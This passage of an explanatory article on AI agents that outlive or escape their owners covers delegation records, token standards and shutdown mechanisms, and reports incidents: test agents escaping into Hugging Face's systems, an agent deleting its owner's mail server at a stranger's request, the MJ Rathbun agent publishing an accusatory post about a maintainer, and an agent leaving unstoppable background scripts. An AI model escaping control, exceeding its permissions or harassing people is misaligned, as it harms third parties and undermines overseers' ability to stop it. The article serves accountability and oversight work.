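# Autonomous processes that outlive or escape the people responsible for them

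## What it means for a process to lose its owner

A process is a running computer program. Most processes have an owner, a person or organisation that wanted the work done, can stop it, and will have to explain if it goes wrong. That person can die, change jobs, lose the password, or wrongly believe the program has ended. The program will usually keep running, because an ordinary computer does not check whether anyone still wants the output. Engineers have met this problem in rented servers that nobody remembers renting, in botnets (networks of infected computers under remote control) whose operators are gone, and in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that in many cases no one can switch off. The problem now also arises with AI agents, which can hold passwords, spend money and start other agents.

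*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes an AI agent as a language model inside a loop. The model plans a step, the surrounding software carries it out with the available tools, the model observes the result, and the loop repeats. The agent's principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. Its owner is the principal on record as answerable for the agent and entitled to stop it. A credential is a key, token or certificate that lets whoever holds it use a system. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent starts to do part of its work.

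*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation as passing on authority and responsibility along with a task. Starting a sub-agent is delegation in this sense, whereas a program that calls a routine to sort a list hands over very little. Delegation therefore raises the question of who is accountable for the outcome, which gets harder to answer as the chain lengthens from one agent to a second and a third.

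### Ana's purchasing agents

Take an employee, Ana, who buys supplies for her firm. She launches a purchasing agent, A, and gives it a login to the firm's ordering system. A starts two sub-agents: B collects quotes from suppliers and C places the orders. Prices change overnight, so C schedules a nightly job to check them, and it rents a server on a company card to run the job. Then Ana leaves the firm. (The purchasing part is not far-fetched. Reid and colleagues point to the company Pactum, whose agents already negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set limits.)

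On Ana's last day, the firm closes her email account and takes back her laptop. Neither step affects A. Its login to the ordering system still works, because the system doesn't check whether Ana is still employed, and the server company still receives its monthly payment. Ana may never have known about the server, since C rented it without asking her, and the accounts department sees only a charge on a card statement. The firm is still a principal, because Ana acted as its employee, but it has lost the only person it had on record as the owner.

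An orphan is a process or resource that is still active although no single current owner knows of it, can stop it and answers for it. The security vendor Obsidian Security reserves the word "orphaned" for roughly the case where an agent keeps running after its creator's or owner's account has been closed. A closed account is easy to look up, but this definition is too narrow. Suppose Ana's agents pass on paper to her manager, who has never heard of them. They are orphans even though the manager's account is still open. Microsoft's *Configure Lifecycle Workflows for Sponsor Mover/Leaver Scenarios* warns that this kind of silent transfer can happen when the person accountable for an agent leaves and the firm has not set up automatic notices.

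### Gone, unaware, unable, escaped

An owner can drop out of the picture in four ways, and what goes missing is different each time.

| Condition | Knowledge | Authority | Ability | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gone (death, departure, dissolution) | Lost with a death; a departed employee keeps it | Ends, or passes to a successor | Usually ends once accounts close or keys are lost | Ends, or passes to a successor |
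| Unaware (believes the work has stopped) | Lost | Kept | Kept | Kept, but idle |
| Unable (lost keys, unchangeable code) | Kept | Kept | Lost | Kept |
| Escaped (runs where the owner has no control) | Often lost | Kept over the process, lacking over the machine | Depends on whoever runs the machine | Depends on who pays for the harm |

The first row covers several different cases. When Ana leaves the firm, she loses her authority at once and her logins soon after, but she still remembers what she set up, and a five-minute phone call to her might turn up something that a search of the firm's systems would miss. That call would be impossible if she had died, and if the firm had dissolved, there might be nobody left with a reason to make it.

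*Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a work of speculative design about agents on blockchains, groups death, lost keys and the collapse of an organisation together because the blockchain records no difference between them. In each case, the wallet still pays and the agent's loop still runs. But the difference is large for the people involved, because someone who has only lost the keys can still warn the agent's trading partners, ask others for help, and appear in court.

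An unaware owner is in some ways the most hopeful case, since a single message would fix the problem. It is probably also common, though the figures come from companies with something to sell. The Paypers' *CSA survey finds 82% of enterprises have unknown AI agents* takes its figure from a January 2026 online survey of 418 IT and security professionals, which the company Token Security commissioned. Respondents can report an unknown agent only after someone has found it, so the survey provides little evidence of how many remain unfound.

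*Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and 44% had not run in 180. A dormant agent may later lose its owner, but dormancy alone does not mean it has, and some agents are meant to run only once a quarter. The dormant agents still had their credentials, however, and about a quarter of them would start on an unsigned request from outside the organisation. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, blames a lack of ownership: "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it". The data do not test that explanation, because they record when an agent last ran, not whether anyone still owns it.

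With inability, unlike unawareness, the owner knows about the process but cannot stop it alone. If Ana had stayed but lost the only password to the rented server, she would know about the nightly job, want it stopped and have the right to stop it, but she would have to ask the server company for help. With some smart contracts, there is no such company to ask.

A process has escaped when it runs on machines its owner does not control. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI got out of their isolated environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July. Between those dates, OpenAI did not know that its agents had escaped. It could still stop them, because the test runs behind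 the activity were on its own machines. In the full form of escape, which Reid and colleagues call rogue replication, an agent copies itself, secures its own computing power and evades shutdown, and nothing is left on the owner's machines to switch off.

The conditions can also follow one another. When Ana leaves, the agents' owner is gone. Her manager inherits the agents but is unaware of them. A year later, the manager finds the server on a card statement but is unable to log in because nobody has the password.

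### Who can stop it and who answers for it

Several people could interfere with C's nightly job. The server company can switch off the machine. The bank can block the card, which would probably lead the server company to do the same. An administrator at Ana's firm can cancel the login to the ordering system, which would stop the orders but leave the job running. None of these people has to answer for what C buys. A supplier with an unpaid invoice would argue that the firm does, but the firm may not know that the server exists.

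Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a system in which organisations register their agents, has a version of this split. Every agent identity must have a "sponsor", who is accountable for its purpose and decides whether it should continue. It may also have an "owner", which Microsoft uses more narrowly to mean the technical administrator who looks after settings and credentials. The owner can be another piece of software, which can delete an agent but can hardly answer for it. A "manager" is responsible for the agent in the organisation's hierarchy but cannot modify or delete it. The sponsor comes closest to combining the two roles, since a sponsor can disable the agent as well as answer for it.

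Someone other than the owner can also direct an agent. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that deleted its owner's entire mail server because another person asked it to, without the owner's knowledge or consent. They ask whether the fault lies with the person who made the request, the agent that complied, the owner who had not set up access controls, or the developers who gave the agent unrestricted access to the machine. Blaming the agent is the least useful of the four answers because it leaves the injured party with nobody to pursue. As Reid and colleagues observe, nobody can sanction an AI or hold it answerable.

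An owner can also remain responsible after losing control. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) describes an "Orphan AI" cut off from its creator in a way the creator may have been unable to foresee or avoid. The law could still make the creator pay under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) raises the opposite possibility, that an owner may avoid liability by arguing that it neither directly controlled nor foresaw its AI's decisions. The choice of rule affects the incentive column above, because strict liability gives an owner a reason to look for an escaped agent, while an owner who can plead lack of control may be better off not looking.

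### Why a Unix parent is not an owner

Programmers also use the word "orphan" in a technical sense that is easy to confuse with the one above. In Unix and related operating systems such as Linux, a process that starts another is its parent. If the parent ends first, the child normally survives as an orphan. The POSIX Programmer's Manual's *_Exit(3p)*, which sets out the shared standard, states, "Termination of a process does not directly terminate its children." There are exceptions, such as the end of a terminal session, which sends a hang-up signal that stops many of the programs running in it. When a child is orphaned, the system records a special system process as its new parent. Historically this was init, process number 1, which is the first to start when the machine boots.

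Init adopts orphaned processes for bookkeeping reasons. When a process ends, a small record of how it ended remains until its parent collects it. If the parent is gone, init collects the record instead. Init holds no information about what the adopted program was for, who wanted it, or whether it is still worth paying to run.

If a process A crashed on a Unix machine, its child processes B and C would keep running, with init as their new parent. An audit that checked only whether every process had a parent would find nothing wrong. Being a process's parent also doesn't confer the right to stop it. Under the rules in *kill(2)*, the Linux manual page on sending signals to processes, the sender must have special privileges or run under a matching user account. Whoever could stop B and C before the crash can therefore still stop them afterward.

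Many healthy programs are orphans in this sense by design. *DAEMON(7)*, a guide to writing background services, tells programmers to have a process start a child, have that child start another, and then end the first child, so that the service passes to process 1, "as all daemons should be". A mail server with a conscientious administrator can therefore have the same parent as a job that everyone has forgotten. Conversely, a process can keep its parent after losing the person responsible for it. B and C have a live parent while A is running, even though Ana has been gone for months.

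Reid and colleagues describe the equivalent failure among AI agents, in which someone terminates a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep running, invisible and ungoverned. Their preferred fix is to make everything the supervisor started shut down with it. That would handle a crash or a deliberate stop, but not Ana's departure, because nobody has told A to stop.

### What an orphaned agent can do that a script cannot

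If Ana had left behind only a script, it would follow a fixed list of instructions, reading prices from a supplier's website every night and copying them into a table. When the supplier redesigned the site, the script would fail every night, wasting the money spent on its server. A thief who found a credential in the script could do more harm, but the script itself would still do only what Ana wrote.

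C can choose its next action. If the supplier's page has moved, its loop of planning, acting and observing may lead it to another page or another supplier. This flexibility was useful while Ana was there to check and correct the results. Hu and Fangting argue that a principal supplies this monitoring and correction without anyone noticing, and that errors compound once it ends. They also predict that ownerless agents will drift until only the behaviour that pays for their running survives. This prediction is speculative, supported by one live experiment, the blockchain project Spore.fun. Losing the principal's correction matters even if an agent doesn't drift. Ana knew that the firm was about to close one of its offices, and she would have told A to stop ordering for it.

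C can also spend money. A script can make standing payments, but somebody fixed the amount and the recipient in advance. C can agree to a price that no one at the firm has seen, with a supplier that has every reason to think it is dealing with the firm.

C can also start other agents. Ordinary programs can start other programs, and a faulty one can fill a machine with copies of itself, but those copies do only what their code specifies. When C starts an agent D to chase late deliveries, it gives D a task and some of its own authority, and D works out how to do the task. If C does this a month after Ana has left, D has a parent, a working login and the use of a company card, but no person has ever been recorded as its owner.

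## Recording who answers for each agent and sub-agent

C started agent D to chase late deliveries for a firm where nobody has heard of D. If D pays a false invoice, someone at the firm will have to trace D back to C, C to A, and A to Ana. A delegation chain makes this possible by recording who passed which authority to whom, from a human principal down to the agent that acted. Most of the parts of such a chain already exist, but they come from several standards and work best when all the agents and services belong to the same organisation.

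### Telling one agent from another

Each entry in the chain needs a name that identifies only one agent. The name of the underlying model won't work, since B and C probably run on the same one. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* about digital fingerprints of a model's weights, which are identical for every agent built from the same release. They instead give each agent a decentralised identifier, a name computed from a cryptographic key. To check that it is dealing with C, another system sends C a message to sign and tests the signature against C's public key. A second copy of the model fails this test unless whoever copied it also stole C's private key.

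Ordinary practice is looser. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, which writes standards for login systems, reports that an agent's identity today is often just a client ID. A program receives this label when it registers with a service, and the label does not distinguish an agent from ordinary software. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used way of connecting agents to outside tools, has relied on a form of registration in which any program can obtain a client ID without naming a developer or company, so an agent can have a valid ID with no record of who is responsible for it.

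### From Ana to an order, link by link

Suppose Ana's firm improves on this by running its own login server using OAuth, the standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf. Ana signs in and approves A's access to the ordering system. The server then issues A an access token, a signed credential that A presents with each request.

A now needs C to place orders. The lazy solution is for A to hand over its own token or, worse, Ana's password. The internet standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) calls an arrangement "impersonation" if the receiving system cannot tell the stand-in from the original. With delegation, C keeps its own identity and the receiving system can see that C is acting for Ana.

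To get a delegated token, C sends the login server two credentials. The subject token represents Ana, and C has it from A. The actor token proves that the program asking is C. If C leaves out the actor token, the result can only be impersonation. The server checks both credentials, and it may also look in the subject token for a field called "may_act", which identifies a party allowed to act for Ana. If everything is in order, the server issues a new token with contents roughly like these (leaving out the expiry time):

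```
{
  "iss": "firm-login-server",
  "aud": "ordering-system",
  "sub": "ana",
  "scope": "create-orders",
  "act": {
    "sub": "agent-C",
    "act": { "sub": "agent-A" }
  }
}
```

The first line identifies the issuer, and the second identifies the system that should accept the token. The subject is Ana, and the scope is what the token permits. The "act" field, short for actor, identifies the agent now acting, and the "act" field nested inside it identifies the agent that acted before. If C later obtained a token for D in the same way, D would be outermost, with C inside D and A inside C.

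When C submits an order, the ordering system checks the server's signature, the intended recipient, the expiry time, the scope and the current actor, C. Under the standard, it must ignore A when deciding whether to accept the order, because earlier actors are "informational only". Their nested names are kept for anyone who investigates afterwards. So if the firm put A on a blocklist after a serious error, the ordering system could not reject C's order merely because A appears one level down.

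The standard also leaves much to the firm. The login server may omit the actor field from the tokens it issues. The standard does not specify how to judge whether Ana's credential is still valid. D was created a month after Ana left, and a server that checked her employment at every exchange would have refused it a token. The exchange also creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling A's token does not by itself cancel C's.

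Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) observe in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the standard also has no common rules for preserving and validating a token's path through several exchanges. Their draft proposes six sets of rules, which differ in how much of the chain each recipient sees. The draft may change or lapse.

### Permissions that can shrink but not grow

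D needs to look up delivery dates and write to carriers, but it doesn't need to buy anything. Tomašev and colleagues argue that an agent delegating a task should pass on only the permissions the task requires, so that a fault or break-in at the far end of the chain does limited damage.

One way to do this is to ask the login server for a narrower token, using the exchange just described. This gives the firm central control and makes revocation simpler, as South notes, but each request takes time. The alternative is a token that its holder can narrow without contacting the issuer, such as a Macaroon or a Biscuit.

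A macaroon works by chaining together keyed hashes. A keyed hash combines a secret key and a message into a short tag that nobody can feasibly work backwards from. The issuer has a secret key *K* and gives C a token with an identifier and a first tag:

$$s_0 = \text{HMAC}(K, \text{identifier})$$

Before handing the token to D, C adds a restriction such as "read delivery dates only" and computes a second tag, using the first one as the key:

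$$s_1 = \text{HMAC}(s_0, \text{restriction})$$

D receives the identifier, the restriction and *s*₁, but not *s*₀. It can add another restriction by repeating the step. Removing C's restriction would require *s*₀, which D cannot recover from *s*₁, so C must keep *s*₀ secret. The receiving system, which holds *K*, recomputes the tags in order and enforces every restriction.

Tomašev and colleagues propose building "delegation capability tokens" on these designs. They also suggest permissions that would govern what an agent may grant to others. C could then be allowed to place orders but not to pass that permission on. D might still have existed, but it could not have bought anything.

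Narrowing a token without the issuer makes agents harder to track, because C can give D a working token while the firm's login server has no record of D. The token need not name D either, since in these designs holding the token proves authority. A firm that wants to know what it is running therefore has a reason to accept the slower method. South also suggests tokens that permit only a fixed number of operations, which work with either method. If D can send only twenty messages, forgetting about it can do only limited damage.

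### Owning an agent and authorising it

So far the chain shows where D's authority came from. It does not follow that anyone answers for D now. Ramil and colleagues separate the two ideas formally. Ownership is a pair consisting of a person and an agent, and it binds the agent to the human responsible for it. Delegation is a longer entry, made up of a person, an agent, a permission, a start time and an end time. In their example, Alice owns AgentX, a trading program, and lets it make trades of up to $50,000 for 30 days. Agent *x* may use permission *p* on behalf of person *u* at time *t* only if all of the following hold:

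$$(u,x)\in \text{Own}$$
$$(u,x,p,t_1,t_2)\in \text{Del} \quad \text{for some } t_1 \le t \le t_2$$
$$\neg\,\text{Revoked}(u,x,p,t)$$

If an administrator removes Ana from the ownership list, A loses its authority at once, even if the delegation had months left. If the administrator then lists Ana's manager as the new owner, A still cannot act, because the old delegation came from Ana. The manager would have to issue a new one, and in doing so would almost certainly notice that A exists.

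The definition has weaknesses too. The ownership pair has no dates, so a firm that overwrites it cannot tell who answered for A last March. The definition also covers only delegation directly from a person to an agent, with no entry for authority that C passes to D, so the rule fits A much better than the agents below it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose a scheme for those lower links in which authority passes down the chain, but whoever accepted a task stays accountable for all of it. If D pays a false invoice, neither C nor A can excuse itself by blaming the agent below it. Each agent checks the work of the one directly below and sends a signed report upwards, so A can judge how well C supervises D without watching D. A building contractor answers for its subcontractors in a similar way. The scheme makes most sense when a different company is responsible for each agent. If A, C and D all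 belong to one firm, finding C at fault gives the supplier nobody new to pursue.

Long chains can still leave nobody answerable, because nobody can expect Ana to audit an agent four steps removed from her. Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks", points agreed in advance at which an agent must either take on full liability for everything below it or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Software ordinarily has no money to pay damages, so taking on liability would require a company or an insurer behind the agent. Asking for new authority is more relevant to orphaned agents. If C had been required to ask Ana before starting D, it would have received no answer, and the lack of a reply would have revealed the missing owner a month after she left.

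*The Start Button Problem* (2025) rejects the term "delegation" for AI systems. It argues that a person who accepts a delegated task takes on responsibility for it, whereas switching on an AI system starts a cycle that the system cannot oppose. Starting A would then be activation, and responsibility would have stayed with the humans. The premise that the system cannot oppose the cycle is disputable, since models do decline some requests. Even without it, the entries for A, C and D help to reconstruct events, but the search for someone answerable has to continue until it reaches a person or an organisation.

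### When the named person leaves

In Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, the person who answers for an agent is its sponsor. Microsoft's documentation is unclear about what happens when a sponsor resigns. *Manage agent identities in your organization* states that the system automatically reassigns sponsorship to the sponsor's manager. But Microsoft's instructions for administrators list this transfer as a task they can select when building a workflow for people who move or leave. Simform, a software services company, concludes that the transfer happens only through such a workflow.

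If Simform is right, a firm that never built the workflow may still list Ana as A's sponsor long after she leaves. If the general description is right, A passes silently to her manager and, as Microsoft points out, keeps its permissions. Under the rule from Ramil and colleagues, A would have stopped until the manager acted. Microsoft's arrangement keeps agents running, which is reasonable for an agent that handles payroll but much less so for one that nobody remembers.

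A firm can name a group as an agent's sponsor so that one resignation does not leave the agent without a sponsor. Under Microsoft's guidance, every direct member of the group has the sponsor's rights. However, each member may assume that another is monitoring the agent.

A sponsor who inherits an agent and knows nothing about it can find out fairly safely what it is for by disabling it and waiting to see who complains. Sponsors can disable an agent or delete it in a recoverable way, but they cannot switch it back on, according to *Agent Owners Sponsors Managers* (2026), a log of changes to Microsoft's documentation. Ana's manager could therefore disable A, but would need the technical owner or an administrator to undo the decision.

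If nobody complains, the manager may want to remove A permanently, and cancelling its tokens won't do that. South distinguishes revocation, which ends an agent's current access, from de-provisioning, which permanently removes its identity and every right attached to it. An agent that has only lost its tokens may keep its registration and its standing with other services, which someone could later use to bring it back.

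To de-provision an agent, a firm deletes it from the central identity system and invalidates its credentials. The firm then notifies every connected service so that each can remove the agent from its own access lists. Finally, the firm transfers or shuts down whatever the agent owned. Firms already do much of this for departing employees with a protocol called SCIM, which creates and closes accounts across many services at once. South describes an experimental draft extension that would give agents their own SCIM entries, including their owners.

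Two things could still go wrong at Ana's firm. C used a card to rent its server from an outside company, and unless someone had listed the server among C's resources, it would keep running after every agent was removed. The firm might also delete too much by erasing A from its logs as well as its access lists. An investigator reading D's token would then find "agent-A" in the innermost field and have no way to learn who had been responsible for A.

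### Looking for the operator of MJ Rathbun

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh had to look for an agent's owner with no delegation chain to consult. He is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python charting library with about 130 million downloads a month. The project had been receiving so much poor code from AI tools that it had begun to require that any new code involve a human who could show that they understood the changes. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes Shambaugh's explanation of the policy.

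An account called crabby-rathbun then proposed a small performance improvement. The account belonged to an agent named MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating autonomous AI agents. Shambaugh routinely closed the request. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) recounts that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had written accusing Shambaugh of prejudice. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue OpenClaw AI wrote and published 'hit piece' on a Python developer* reports that the agent later apologised. By then people had read the accusation, and The Decoder reported that about a quarter of commenters believed the agent.

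Shambaugh could see the agent's account and blog, but not the person behind them. He wrote a series of public posts about the case, including one on forensics. That post, The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, still describes the agent as "of unknown ownership". The answer came when the operator chose to come forward. Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reports that by 21 February the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine and server, and the agent's profile said it would stop all activity indefinitely.

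MJ Rathbun's operator knew that the agent was running and could shut it down, so it was never an orphan. But Shambaugh had no way to reach the operator, or even to learn whether there was one. The agent had its own accounts and switched between models from several suppliers. Slashdot quotes Shambaugh as saying that "No one company had the full picture of what this AI was doing". The code-hosting site would have had whatever details the operator gave on registering, the server company would have had a customer record, and each model supplier would have had a billing account, but Shambaugh had no access to any of these.

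Matplotlib's policy was a check at the receiving end, and it kept the code change out. But no maintainer has to approve a blog post. A delegation chain would have helped Shambaugh only if the blog's host or the code-hosting site had asked for one.

Finding the operator did not settle who was to blame, either. OpenClaw agents have an editable file that describes their character, and the standard template includes a line addressed to the agent, "This file is yours to evolve", according to The Decoder. Either the operator or the agent might have written the lines that led to the attack. Deleting the machines probably made it harder to establish which of them did.

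### Where the record falls short

A complete record can still be useless if the named sponsor, like Ana's manager, has never heard of the agent. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a worse case, in which an organisation puts people in a delegation chain mainly to absorb the blame, without giving them meaningful control over what happens. They also ask how many agents one person can supervise before they get tired and make mistakes. An auditor could find problems that a database query would miss by asking the named person what the agent does and how they would stop it today.

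Shared accounts obscure who took each action. If five buyers and three agents use one login to an ordering system, the log shows them as a single user. South notes that even when an agent uses only its own user's account, the service's records often don't distinguish its actions from the user's. Agents that operate a web browser by clicking and typing are especially hard to tell apart from people, because they bypass the interfaces where a service would check a token. One agent may also serve a team whose members have different permissions, and South found no popular protocol designed for that.

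Delegation between organisations raises further problems. Suppose D asks an agent at a freight company to find a missing parcel, and that agent asks another at a warehouse. The warehouse has no reason to trust names that Ana's login server made up. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft standard, says that existing specifications supply useful parts but no consistent way of representing such relationships across the different kinds of token. Better formats would help with that, but not if the freight company preferred to keep its suppliers secret, which Tomašev and colleagues list as a reason why one party may refuse to expose the next. Their signed reports partly solve this because the freight company can vouch for the warehouse's work without opening up its systems, though Ana's firm then has to trust the freight company's word.

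Even an unbroken chain doesn't show why an agent acted as it did. Suppose C orders 10,000 office chairs. The token shows that C had permission to create orders for Ana, and its signature shows that the login server issued the token. Neither shows whether Ana gave a careless instruction, C misread a sensible one, or a supplier hid text on its website to trick C into buying. In the last case, C would have used valid credentials for someone else's purposes, which security engineers call the confused deputy problem.

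Google's Agent Payments Protocol tries to record some of what is missing, namely what the user wanted. As South describes it, the user signs an "intent mandate" with the general instruction, then a "cart mandate" approving the particular purchase. Comparing the two would show whether the chairs matched the request. But for tasks approved in advance, the agent may produce the cart mandate itself if the purchase meets the stated conditions. C's overnight purchases would fall under that exception, so the only human signature in the file would be on an instruction Ana gave before she left.

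Ramil and colleagues concede that their system can tie a loss to an owner but can make the owner pay only from money locked up beforehand. Courts have to enforce any other payment, using the evidence the system supplies.

### The privacy objection

A rule that every agent must identify its owner would also create a lot of information about people who have done nothing wrong. South warns that the traceability auditors want also lets others follow a person's agents across services and profile that person's behaviour. Ana's orders of printer paper reveal little about her, but an agent's medical bookings or questions about debt relief would reveal much more about its owner. Identification could become compulsory in practice even without a law. South foresees a two-tier web, where sites welcome identified agents and restrict anonymous ones.

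One reply is that an agent can disclose less. Ramil and colleagues let it present different facts to each party, so a compliance auditor might see the identifiers of the agent and its owner but nothing about the model or its performance. Every disclosure must include the agent's identifier, though, so two services could still match their records. Cryptographic proofs can show, for example, that an agent has permission to read medical data without revealing which agent it is. South considers them promising but hard to combine with existing identity standards and regulation.

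Jones and colleagues allow a token to represent an anonymous or pseudonymous user. A pseudonym works well for a firm, because a supplier with a complaint needs to reach the firm, and the firm's login server can connect the pseudonym to Ana. A private individual who runs an agent at home has no such intermediary. Some other body would have to keep the list of real names, which both thieves and governments would want.

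Compulsory identification is also weakest against the people it most needs to catch, because someone who sets up an agent to harass others can give a false name or use a service that doesn't ask for one. The people who would comply are mostly honest, and they would lose some privacy. But honest people lose track of agents too, and for them it might be enough to require that every agent carry an address that reaches someone able to stop it, whether or not it reveals who that is. Shambaugh could have used such an address on the first day. At Ana's firm, it would have helped only if someone had redirected it when she left.

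## Stopping an agent and everything it started

Someone who wants to stop an agent may also have to stop other things it started. The fourth case study in *Agents of Chaos*, from February 2026, involved two agents, Ash and Flux. Each ran around the clock on its own virtual machine with unrestricted access to the command line, and they talked to people and to each other on Discord. Both used OpenClaw, which gives an agent two ways to act without being prompted. A "heartbeat" wakes the agent every 30 minutes to go through a checklist, and a cron job runs a task at scheduled times.

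The idea for the experiment came from a false alarm. Some agents seemed to be answering each other endlessly, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers then tried to create a real loop through requests from a non-owner, someone who could chat with the agents but had no administrative authority over them.

First, the non-owner asked Ash to keep checking its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, at growing intervals, and stopped. The second request could trap Ash in a loop, because Ash had to write the time of each check into a file and also watch that file for signs that it had gone stale, so every check would change the file. Instead of looping, Ash wrote two shell scripts, one to update the file and one to monitor it, started both in the background with nothing to end them, and reported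 that the setup was complete. When the non-owner asked what ten such requests would do, Ash listed several problems, including "Hard to manage/kill later". It then offered to build a more scalable version and left both scripts running.

In the third attempt, Flux mistook its own messages for those of a second copy of itself and took about six minutes to resolve the confusion. In the fourth, the non-owner told each agent to respond to the other's posts and add a question. The agents did this for about an hour, designing a protocol for coordinating agents as they went, and then ended their relay jobs on their own. Flux also scheduled a job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash.

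The hour-long conversation is more striking, but the scripts are more troublesome to leave behind. Anyone in the chat channel could watch the conversation. The scripts did not need a language model, so they would have kept running even if the owner had stopped talking to Ash or closed the account with the model's supplier. Switching off the whole virtual machine would have stopped them. Doing the same at Ana's firm would not stop C's nightly job, because C rented a separate server for it.

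The case study shows that agents can do this but doesn't measure how often they do. The researchers were trying to provoke loops, and they ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. In the study, agents rarely created cron jobs unless their owner told them to. Cron jobs also often failed to run until an upgrade on 10 February, two days after the relay, so Flux's indefinite job may not have been very reliable at first.

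### When the stop arrives before the work has ended

Nobody told Ash's scripts to stop, but Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested what happens when someone does give that order, using six frameworks (software libraries for building agents). By Khan's standard, nothing more from a run should take effect once the caller has learned that it has stopped, whether through cancellation or a timeout. A "cancellation orphan" is an action that takes effect after the caller has seen the cancellation go through, and a "timeout zombie" is one that takes effect after a reported timeout.

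Each test was a very small program, with no language model, in which a tool added a line to a log. Khan checked whether the line appeared after the caller had received notice of the stop. In the table, "late" means the line appeared after that notice.

| Framework | Cancellation | Timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Late on a worker thread, clean if asynchronous | Late |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late on a worker thread | Clean |
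| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late on a worker thread, clean if asynchronous | Late |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late on a worker thread, clean if asynchronous | Clean if asynchronous; refuses to set a timeout on other tools |
| CrewAI | Late on a worker thread | Caller learns of the timeout only after the work has taken effect |
| LangGraph.js (JavaScript) | Late even if asynchronous | Late |

A worker thread is a separate strand of execution inside a program. Asynchronous Python code can be cancelled at the points where it pauses. Code on a worker thread has no such points, and Python has no safe way to end a thread by force. A developer who moves a tool from asynchronous code to a worker thread, perhaps for speed, may therefore lose the ability to cancel it and not notice. In JavaScript, cancellation failed even for the asynchronous version.

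The timeout results vary more, which suggests that better designs are possible. The OpenAI library rejects a timeout it can't enforce. CrewAI avoids a false report only by making the caller wait past the deadline. LangGraph's Python version and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout for a whole run, so Khan imposed a deadline from outside. Those two results therefore partly reflect how Python behaves.

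Khan also tested Temporal, an engine for long-running work whose documentation describes cancellation as cooperative. A task that regularly reported it was still running received the cancellation and stopped, but without those reports the same task finished its work after the caller had seen it cancelled.

These tests also show only that the failure can happen, not how often it does. Khan regards the harm as fairly contained, since each failure involves only one action that was already under way. That is reasonable for an action like sending an email, but a single late action that starts a sub-agent or schedules a nightly job is enough to create an orphan.

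### Sub-agents that survive their supervisor

Reid and colleagues want a supervising agent to pass a shutdown signal down to the agents below it. Because that signal can fail, they add a limit on how long each agent can live and caps on the number of sub-agents, the rate at which they call other services, and the resources they consume. The caps do not stop an orphaned agent, but they limit how much it can do and consume. They also argue that withdrawing a permission in the middle of a task should interrupt the agents working on it, whereas many systems would check permission only at the start.

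These controls suit a firm that governs all the agents involved, but they don't settle who sends the signal if the supervisor has crashed. Computer scientists worked on much the same question 45 years ago, when they were learning to spread a program across several machines. Nelson (1981), in *Remote Procedure Call*, studied programs that run a procedure on another machine as though it were on their own. Suppose A calls C on a second machine, and C calls D on a third. If A's machine crashes, C and D keep working on an answer that A can no longer receive. Nelson called such calls orphans, although they have lost their caller rather than their owner. He described three ways to get rid of them.

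In "extermination", each machine keeps a list of the machines it has called and a list of the machines that have called it, both on storage that survives a crash. When A's machine restarts, it sends every machine it had called an order to kill the work done on its behalf. C's machine kills C and passes the order on to D's. A's machine resumes normal operation only after this is finished. The method adds almost no work when nothing has crashed, because a list usually changes only when two machines first communicate. But if D's machine is down or cut off, nobody can confirm that D is dead, and A's machine may wait indefinitely.

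"Expiration" does not depend on reaching anyone. Every remote call carries a time limit, which any further calls inherit, and each machine kills the calls whose time has passed. This requires roughly synchronised clocks, and a limit that is too short kills work that somebody still wants. Nelson therefore suggested a generous limit, as a fallback for when extermination fails. If each call gets at most a period *E* and the clocks differ by at most *s*, the recovering machine waits for

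$$2E + s$$

The first *E* gives the calls time to expire. The second is needed because each machine checks for expired calls only once every *E*, and *s* allows for clock error.

"Reincarnation" works without synchronised clocks. A machine whose extermination has failed declares a new numbered period, called an epoch, and ends all the work it is doing for other machines. Every message carries its sender's epoch number. A machine that receives a higher number than its own also ends its work for other machines. If it receives a lower number, it rejects the message and replies with the new number. The new epoch spreads through ordinary traffic, but this also ends a lot of healthy work. In a gentler version, each machine first checks whether its callers are still running and ends only the work of those that don't reply, including any that are merely cut off.

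The guarantee is also weaker, because an orphan can continue until the new epoch reaches its machine. Nelson promised only that it would die before its caller started new work there, and he had not implemented any of the three algorithms. Still, one idea from reincarnation is useful for AI agents. A number on each message lets the receiver refuse old work without knowing anything else about the sender.

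### An orphan that starts after its parent has stopped

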